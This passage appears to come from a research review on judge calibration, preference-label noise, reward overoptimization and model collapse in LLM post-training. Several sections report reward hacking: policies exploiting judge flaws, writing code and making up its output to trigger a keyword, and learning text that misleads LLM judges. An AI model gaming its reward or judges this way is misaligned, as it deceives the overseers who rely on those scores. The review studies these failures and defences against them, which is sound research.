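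| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases and beat label smoothing in six, which suggests that fitting a weight to each pair usually helps more than softening every label equally. The noise-corrected loss, which uses one flip rate for all pairs, did worse than plain DPO on both models by this measure.

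The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, depended on setting the starting reliability to 0.9. With 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues also report these trials on AlpacaEval 2, so the best setting probably looks somewhat better there than it would on a new benchmark.

These datasets don't record who labelled each pair, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. Differences in weight therefore come entirely from the trained model's predictions. The gains for DPO were similar on MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators. Scores rose from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama.

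Calibration affects the weights through $p$. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's preferences are perfectly calibrated. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.01 when the correct value is 0.3, that label gets a weight of only 8% despite having a 79% chance of being right. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause such errors. In a test with a small model and deliberately corrupted labels, the estimates stayed close to the true reliability, so moderate miscalibration may do little harm.

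### Filtering by stated confidence and by order

The MultiPref annotators also stated how confident they were. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) removed every label that an annotator had marked as "not confident" or a random guess, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the rest. They compared this with their own method, which estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes and infers the likely preference for each pair. It then drops tied pairs and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. All figures are win rates in percent.

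| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Simple vote without low-confidence labels | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Re-estimated preferences only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Re-estimated preferences and weights | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Filtering by annotators' confidence gave mixed results, and the test was too weak to show much about whether it helps. The filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), because annotators had marked the other 96% as fairly or absolutely confident. The 1.5-point gain on Arena-Hard is smaller than the standard error, which is about 2.2 points for a win rate near 45% on 500 prompts. The confidence ratings also came from people rating their own labels, and an LLM judge's calibrated confidence could be more useful.

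Weighting by agreement had no measurable effect on its own, similar to the null result for Li's reliability weights on preference datasets. The published formula varies the weights only mildly, from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote. Most of the gain came from re-estimating the preferences, which also raised the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29%.

When a judge has no usable confidence score, a verdict that changes with the order of the responses can still be a sign of uncertainty. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used this sign to filter preference labels in a very small RLAIF experiment. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote short Chinese essays, and GLM-5.3-Flash judged 382 pairs in both orders. Qian kept the 307 pairs on which the two verdicts agreed, using 240 for training and 67 for testing.

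After a first training run on 89 filtered pairs, the judge preferred the trained model's essay in 18 of 24 test comparisons and the original model's in two, with four ties. Counting ties as half, that is a win rate of 0.83 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.94). The same judge had supplied the training labels, so this result shows that the model learned the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. No run used unfiltered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

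Training on all 240 pairs then caused essay length to collapse to a median of 75 characters, though the prompt asked for about 300. The shorter essay had won in 68% of the kept pairs. A preference for short essays doesn't depend on the order in which the essays are shown, so the filter didn't remove it. Adding a small term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred essays stopped the collapse, and the resulting model had a win rate of 0.77.

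The filter also misses some guesses, because a judge that guesses independently in each order gives matching verdicts half the time. If all 75 discarded pairs were such guesses, about 75 of the 307 kept pairs would be guesses too. Far fewer guesses would remain if the discarded pairs came from a strong preference for one position.

### Changing the confidence and nothing else

None of these studies varies a judge's calibration by measured amounts while holding its accuracy fixed. The comparisons in *Constitutional AI* come closest, because rounding or clamping a label changes its probability but not which response wins, but the researchers didn't measure the calibration of the clamped labels. In the other studies, a better method usually also changes which labels are right or how many pairs remain, so a gain can't be credited to calibration.

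In a fairly simple experiment, a team could take one judge's verdicts on a fixed set of pairs and run training separately with its raw probabilities, recalibrated ones, and deliberately overconfident or underconfident versions. Every run would use the same winner for each pair and the same number of training steps. One more run should give every pair the same probability, equal to the judge's average accuracy. If that run did as well as the recalibrated one, the benefit of recalibration would come from lowering overall confidence, as clamping does, and the judge's ability to tell easy pairs from hard ones would add nothing.

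### What filtering removes

The main objection to filtering preference data is that a low-confidence label may reflect taste rather than error. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between annotators came from differences in taste. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

Dropping contested pairs has nevertheless improved benchmark scores. The clearest case in Huang and colleagues' results is Llama-3-8B trained on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 30.3% before training. Training on labels from simple votes lowered it to 28.6%, while their method, which turned 32% of the pairs into ties and dropped them, raised it to 40.3%. But AlpacaEval 2 and PrefCleanBench's reward scores are both based on one overall idea of a good answer, so a model that had stopped serving the 40% of users who preferred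 the other response could still score well.

Discounting contested pairs more heavily has also failed. Huang and colleagues tried weights that gave an evenly split pair no influence and a pair with a 3–1 vote less than a fifth of the influence of a unanimous one. The length-controlled win rate was 35.5%, no better than plain DPO, while the milder weights reached 38.3%. They attribute the lower win rate to weaker and less stable training, but losing useful pairs could also have contributed. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs with a small reward gap lowered the score at every step, from 4.11 without removal to 3.99 at 10% and 3.73 at 40%.

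When labels record which answer is correct, a wrong label doesn't represent anybody's taste, so less is lost by removing it. But low confidence is concentrated on hard problems, so filtering by confidence can remove too many of them. In the routing trials by Li, Miao and colleagues, JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 on 75% of RewardBench pairs and 35% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Keeping only those pairs would turn an even mix of the two benchmarks into one that is 68% RewardBench. Some developers want easier training data. Selective DPO, a 2025 method that Cao and colleagues describe, deliberately removes examples that are too difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are right.

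Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, provide some evidence that strict filtering can do more harm than good. They trained a model to judge answers to questions about images, using pairs of answers it had generated itself. The preferred answer was the known correct one in one version and the most common of 16 sampled answers in the other, provided at least five samples agreed, so some labels in the second version were wrong. In both versions, they kept only the pairs where the judge chose the preferred answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown.

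The majority-vote version scored 8.6% higher on a reasoning test and 9.5% higher on a test of visual questions, partly because more of its pairs passed the final filter. When the researchers cut it to the same number of pairs as the other version, its results got worse, but it kept some of its lead. They suggest that a judge can also pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as preferring its style, and then learn from that reasoning. The experiment trained a judge and didn't filter by its stated confidence, so the result may not carry over to training a model on filtered labels.

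When a unit test or proof checker can determine which answer is correct, running it on low-confidence correctness pairs is an alternative to dropping them. This keeps the hard problems in the training set and gives them better labels.

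## Reinforcement learning against a judge and reward hacking

Filtering works on a fixed set of labels, which developers can inspect before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes new answers at every step, and a judge or reward model scores them. Training favours answers that the judge overrates, so the measured reward can keep rising after real quality has started to fall. Detecting this requires a second measure of quality that is not used in training.

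### The gold-reward experiment

Human labels are too expensive to supply that second measure throughout a training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. For the optimisation they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

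They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and starting output distributions. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence and the gold score starting at zero, two simple curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which sets the early rise, and its own $\beta$, which sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen only for illustration, best-of-n gives these values:

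| Responses sampled | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only acted like stopping early, because the gold score at any distance was the same with or without it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when models are optimised directly on preferences, without a reward model.

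Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the gold score's variance. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score is then 75% of the proxy score, with both measured from their averages. The proxy score is too high, but the response with the highest proxy score is still the best choice, and further optimisation doesn't lower the expected gold score. Calibration would fix this error completely, because a calibrated proxy would give the expected gold score instead.

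They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

### What recalibration changes during training

Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies only after the experiments, by multiplying the scores by a constant. They point out that doing so earlier would not have changed the results of best-of-n sampling, and probably not those of reinforcement learning either, since their optimiser adapts to the scale of the loss. With a KL penalty the constant would matter, because it changes the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

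Recalibrating a judge's confidence can change training if it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that answer. Suppose a judge gives three answers confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 of being correct, but answers with those confidences are actually correct 90%, 60% and 50% of the time.

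| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Advantage from raw confidence | +0.82 | +0.59 | −1.41 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Advantage from calibrated confidence | +1.37 | −0.39 | −0.98 |

Recalibration keeps the answers in the same order, but it reverses the push on answer 2 and strengthens the push towards answer 1. If answer 1 is one of the judge's confident errors, the policy learns it faster.

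### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, graded by a program with access to the correct answers, and deliberately added errors to the program's verdicts. Random errors flipped a verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the answer. Systematic errors depended on features of the answer, many of which the models could learn to include or avoid.

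| Error put into the verdicts | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips of 20% or 50% of right or of wrong answers | Slower learning, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Slower learning until the policy drops the format |
| Accepting answers that are nearly right | Stops improving early |
| Accepting any answer that contains "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
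| Accepting any answer that contains "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because the policy learned a different behavior with each. It put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal reasoning, but with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with correct verdicts. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and training could collapse even if the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at first.

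Calibrated confidence can reveal random errors. If 20% of verdicts flip at random, a modest labelled sample will show the error rate, and 0.8 is the best possible confidence for each verdict. But if few answers in the sample contain the word "python", a judge with the "python" flaw would be right about nearly all of them, and a confidence of 0.99 would look well calibrated. Confidence would reveal the flaw only if it happened to drop on answers containing the word.

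For random errors there is also a simple theory. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in the survey rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.90. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. Theory predicts that such errors slow a policy's learning but don't stop it as long as $J$ is positive. One model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But another model collapsed when rewards were flipped on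 30% of questions, so the theory is incomplete.

Developers who know both error rates can correct each reward $\tilde r$ by replacing it with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}.$$

With the LLM verifier's rates, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. These rewards average to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A small $J$ makes the corrected rewards very noisy. The correction also has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

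A calibrated confidence could replace this correction without requiring the two error rates. When it is used as the reward, its average already equals the share of right answers. It can also vary from case to case, whereas the correction, like the one for flipped preference labels, assumes the same error rates everywhere. Gupta and Joshi report that noise corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers in one study and up to 6.7 points in another. One such correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. None of the studies tested these corrections against an error that the policy could exploit.

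### Which flaws a policy finds

A flaw affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict reward hacking before training starts. For each flaw, they calculated the exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that would trigger the flaw, and FPR is how often the judge accepts such answers. Their product is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step.

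One study examined 14 kinds of empty answer that LLM judges sometimes accept. In 36 training runs with seven judges, the judge's verdict was the only reward, and a hidden program checked the real answers. The policy almost never produced empty answers by itself, so the researchers first added some to its fine-tuning data. The experiment shows which flaw a policy finds first, but gives little evidence of how often hacking happens in ordinary training. Runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

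In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it started with the one that had the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Low judge accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379, compared with 0.974 for exposure. One verifier was right more often than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), yet on hard problems the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

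Calibration checks would probably miss flaws this rare. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92 accepted answers out of 256 per step, which would add at most 0.0075 to the judge's ECE.

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47, while each of six accepted answers has an advantage of 0.54. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it very strongly.

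### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

One way to limit reward hacking is to lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. This uncertainty can be estimated with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, by measuring how much their scores differ. Two papers from 2023 tested this idea: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger, and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues. Both found that ensembles help, and the second found that they do not eliminate reward hacking.

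Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ensemble rules from one formula. With $r$ for a member's score and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This approaches the members' average score as $\beta$ grows and their lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. The next table applies these rules to three responses, with five members and $\beta = 1$.

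| Response | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Bad, and one member notices | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Bad, and no member notices | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

All three cautious rules reject the second response, which the plain average would prefer to the good one. None of them rejects the third, because the members agree and so there is no spread to penalise. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards responses of this third type. Shared errors are common because models often learn from similar data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. This fits the routing results, where other judges repeated most of JEV's confident errors.

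Newer methods get the measure of doubt from a single model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that 90% of them contain the true reward. The width of a range gives a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s},$$

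where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance left after subtracting the average noise. A wide range makes the first factor small.

In the paper's example, a policy writes four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded one that confuses the reward model scores 20, and the average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The new weight reduces the padded answer's advantage to almost nothing. But the formula still subtracts the unweighted average, which the padded answer raises, so the good answer's advantage stays negative. Without the padded answer, the average would be 5.3 and the good answer would be well above it.

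Pan and colleagues state that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report only predictions on fixed datasets. The model explained 54.3% of the variance in human ratings on the half of HelpSteer responses where it was most confident, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy's outputs move far from the calibration data.

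*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures hacking and reports a 93.6% reduction from giving uncertain rewards less weight. The result comes from GridWorld, a set of simple tasks on a grid, not from language models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features are unusual compared with those from the model before reinforcement learning. This could catch strange outputs on which every ensemble member agrees, but it would also penalise new kinds of good answers.

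### Asking a stronger judge during training

A system can also replace an uncertain reward with a better one instead of lowering it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cascade to do this during training. A fast reward model compares most pairs of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the pairs that are unlike those the reward model was trained on.

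Their reward model takes two answers at once and predicts the difference in reward between them. Preference data determine only these differences, so separately trained models that score single answers can give different scores even when they predict the same preferences. The spread of those scores would then be a poor measure of uncertainty.

The last layer of the reward model approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. Let $g$ be the layer's raw estimate of the reward difference, $\phi$ the features of the pair and $\Sigma$ a matrix that records which features the training data covered poorly. The model then calculates

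$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. An unfamiliar pair has a large $u$, which shrinks the predicted difference $p$ towards zero. A familiar pair on which people are evenly split has a $g$ near zero and a small $u$.

Only $u$ triggers a call to the judge, because it reflects epistemic uncertainty, which a stronger judge can reduce. A small $g$ reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with a stronger judge. The final probability mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

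During training, the policy writes four answers to each prompt. The advantage of answer $i$ is its average reward difference from the other three:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne i} \tilde p_{ij}.$$

For familiar pairs, $\tilde p_{ij}$ is the reward model's $p$. For the others, it is 0 if the judge declares a tie. A win counts as $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$ for a very small $\epsilon$, as if the judge were almost certain.

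One verdict can therefore outweigh all the reward model's estimates. Suppose the reward model puts answer $i$ ahead of one rival by 0.4 and behind another by 0.2, and the judge prefers it to a third. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the win counts as 4.6 and the advantage is 1.6. If the judge were right on 80% of such pairs, a calibrated win would count as 1.39 and the advantage would be 0.53. The system accounts for the reward model's uncertainty but not the judge's, except when the judge declares a tie.

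Xu and colleagues compared this routing with sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The first two columns below show the verdicts' accuracy, and the third shows the trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, where another LLM judge compares the policy's answers with a reference model's.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs sent to the judge | 87.3% | 68.0% | 28.1% |
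| Most uncertain pairs sent | 91.6% (42.5% of pairs) | 81.9% (44.1%) | 29.8% (18.3%) |
| Random pairs sent | 89.1% | 77.1% | 28.5% (17.5%) |
| All pairs sent | 92.3% | 88.1% | – |

On RewardBench, routing 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gave 86% of the improvement from routing all of them. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the evaluation took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for random routing. Routing all the pairs took 1,113 seconds.

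The effect on the trained policy is much less certain. A win rate near 29% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points, larger than the differences in the last column. Still, uncertainty routing beat random routing on Arena-Hard at all three thresholds tested. Random routing at the two stricter thresholds gave 26.5% and 27.7%, below the 28.1% for no routing. This drop may be chance, or the judge's near-certain verdicts may have outweighed useful estimates on familiar pairs.

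The experiment didn't measure over-optimisation. Each policy trained for one pass through about 20,000 prompts, and no gold reward tracked its quality during training. In principle, $u$ should rise as the policy's answers become less familiar, and the system would then call the strong judge more often. Those extra calls offer no protection when a bad answer looks familiar or when the judge is wrong.

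### Reasoning judges and rubrics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-reward design with modern judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then trained policies against these smaller judges.

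Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually hacked it. The training judge gave most of these policies close to the maximum score of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but the policies still hacked the training judge. A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking either. The result was different for judges trained on the gold judge's own reasoning.

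| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge on fixed data | Gold score still high late in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

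A judge's agreement on fixed data didn't predict whether it would work for reinforcement learning. The rubric judge failed despite having the highest agreement in the table, while the 4B judge seemed to succeed with the lowest.

Its apparent success was also reward hacking. The researchers read the policy's outputs and found that it had learned to write text that misleads LLM judges, including the gold judge and GPT-4.1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard. The training judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning and probably its blind spots, so the gold score was no longer an independent measure of quality. Gao and colleagues' design depends on that independence, which is harder to ensure when the policy and both judges are capable language models.

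Rubrics can make each verdict easier by splitting a judgment into separate criteria, but they can omit important ones. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training against a weak judge. The share did not rise with a strong judge. Yet judges given no rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. A calibrated confidence that each criterion was met would not have revealed this problem, because the verdicts could be correct even with a flawed rubric.

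In another study from the survey, fine-tuning a judge on answers it had wrongly accepted had clearer effects. The average number of false acceptances in later training runs fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses seen before. A new search still found answers that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on the outputs that mattered, but nobody reported whether its calibration improved.

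### A calibrated judge in training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closest to testing calibration itself. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One judge used the ordinary probability of its answer token. The other, a "decision model" from the authors' own company, FuturixAI, had further training and a separate output layer for giving probabilities. Both judges averaged their results over the order of the options. Before training began, Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated both on the same 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key hidden from the judges.

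| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy after training | ECE during training | AUROC during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models can improve under rewards that carry no information. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Here the random reward had almost no effect, so the judges' information caused most of the gain.

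The comparison between the two judges doesn't show that better calibration helps. The trained policies, from one run each, differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The decision model also ranked answers better, which could explain any real difference between the policies. When only one of eight answers was right, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge. Much of the difference in ECE may have had no effect on training, because both judges were underconfident on average, and subtracting the group's average reward removes any error that all the answers share.

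Neither judge was hacked, so the experiment couldn't show whether calibration reduces hacking. The runs lasted only 100 steps. In one study from the survey, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's scores started to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The decision model might have resisted hacking for that long, but this experiment was too short to test that.

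None of these experiments shows that better calibration reduces reward hacking independently of better accuracy or ranking. As with preference labels, a direct test would change only the judge's confidence. The judge would also need a known flaw, and training would have to continue well past the point where hacking begins, with a hidden checker measuring real quality. The three-answer example suggests that calibration would change how the policy learns from middling answers, but wouldn't stop it from learning to exploit the flaw if the judge gave its highest confidence to answers that exploit it.

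The evidence on whether confidence stays informative as the policy changes is better, but mixed. Over 100 steps on the full problem set, the decision model's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. In a separate run on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the decision model's average confidence was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and it accepted 9 to 10% of the wrong answers throughout. The overconfidence therefore came mostly from the lower share of right answers, which a small labelled sample could correct for. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose using about 100 labels from the hard problems, but they tested this only on fixed data, where 100 labels lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

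Recalibration can't help once a judge's scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones. This happened to Liu and colleagues, whose training judge gave nearly every answer a 9. Outside reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

Fresh labels from the current policy address both problems, but they may be needed often. If a run of total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy trained at each stage, the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$, assuming each new proxy is as good as the first. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. According to the survey, using the perfect checker every ten steps was enough to turn an early plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse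 required using it every second step.

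## Repeated training on judged outputs and model collapse

A policy's judged answers often become training data for the next model, and anything lost in one round may be missing from every later one. Researchers use "collapse" for several kinds of loss, and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and two research groups disagreed about whether this was collapse.

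Three kinds of loss matter for AI feedback, and better confidence from a judge would affect each differently. Models can degrade over generations of training on model-made data. A single model can lose variety in its outputs after preference training. In preference collapse, training drives a minority preference towards zero.

### Degradation over generations

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which each model is trained on the outputs of the one before. In early collapse, models lose rare kinds of output. In late collapse, the outputs look little like the original data and often vary much less. The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare kinds of text. If one text in 1,000 is of some rare kind, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model that copies that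 sample exactly will never produce one. Limits on what a network can represent and flaws in the training procedure add further errors.

Repeated training can eliminate a kind of answer through random sampling alone, even when no judge is involved and the sampling favours neither side. Suppose 60% of answers to "Please suggest a drink" recommend coffee and 40% tea, and each generation learns the exact shares in 100 answers sampled from the previous generation. One drink eventually disappears, after about 135 generations on average, and there is a 40% chance that it is coffee. Schaeffer and colleagues show in *Position* that the expected time grows in proportion to the number of samples, so with a million answers it would take over a million generations, though rare kinds of output disappear much sooner.

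Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on generated text with OPT-125m, a small language model, and Wikipedia articles. Each model generated a continuation for every 64-token block in the training set, and the next model trained on those continuations. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the results, when no original text was kept, perplexity on real text (a measure of prediction error) rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The outputs became more typical on average, but later models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so that choice may explain some of the shift toward typical outputs.

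### Loss of variety after preference training

Preference training can reduce variety in a single round, even with an accurate reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers. People prefer one of them to each of the others 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5, and have no preference among the other nine. Under the usual objective, training multiplies the favourite's odds against each other answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The favourite's share rises from 10% to 15% with $\beta = 1$, and to 94% with $\beta = 0.1$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the ideal model always gives the highest-scoring answer.

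Schaeffer and colleagues consider this sort of narrowing a more pressing problem than the catastrophic failures usually associated with model collapse. A calibrated judge wouldn't prevent it, because the narrowing comes from how the objective uses the judge's confidence. The judge in the example could report exactly 62% for every comparison with the favourite, and the narrowing would still occur.

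### A 60/40 split under hard and soft labels

Preference collapse is the loss of some views from a model's answers, which can happen even if the wording stays varied. For example, a model could recommend coffee in a hundred different ways and never suggest tea. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, as in the example with ten answers.

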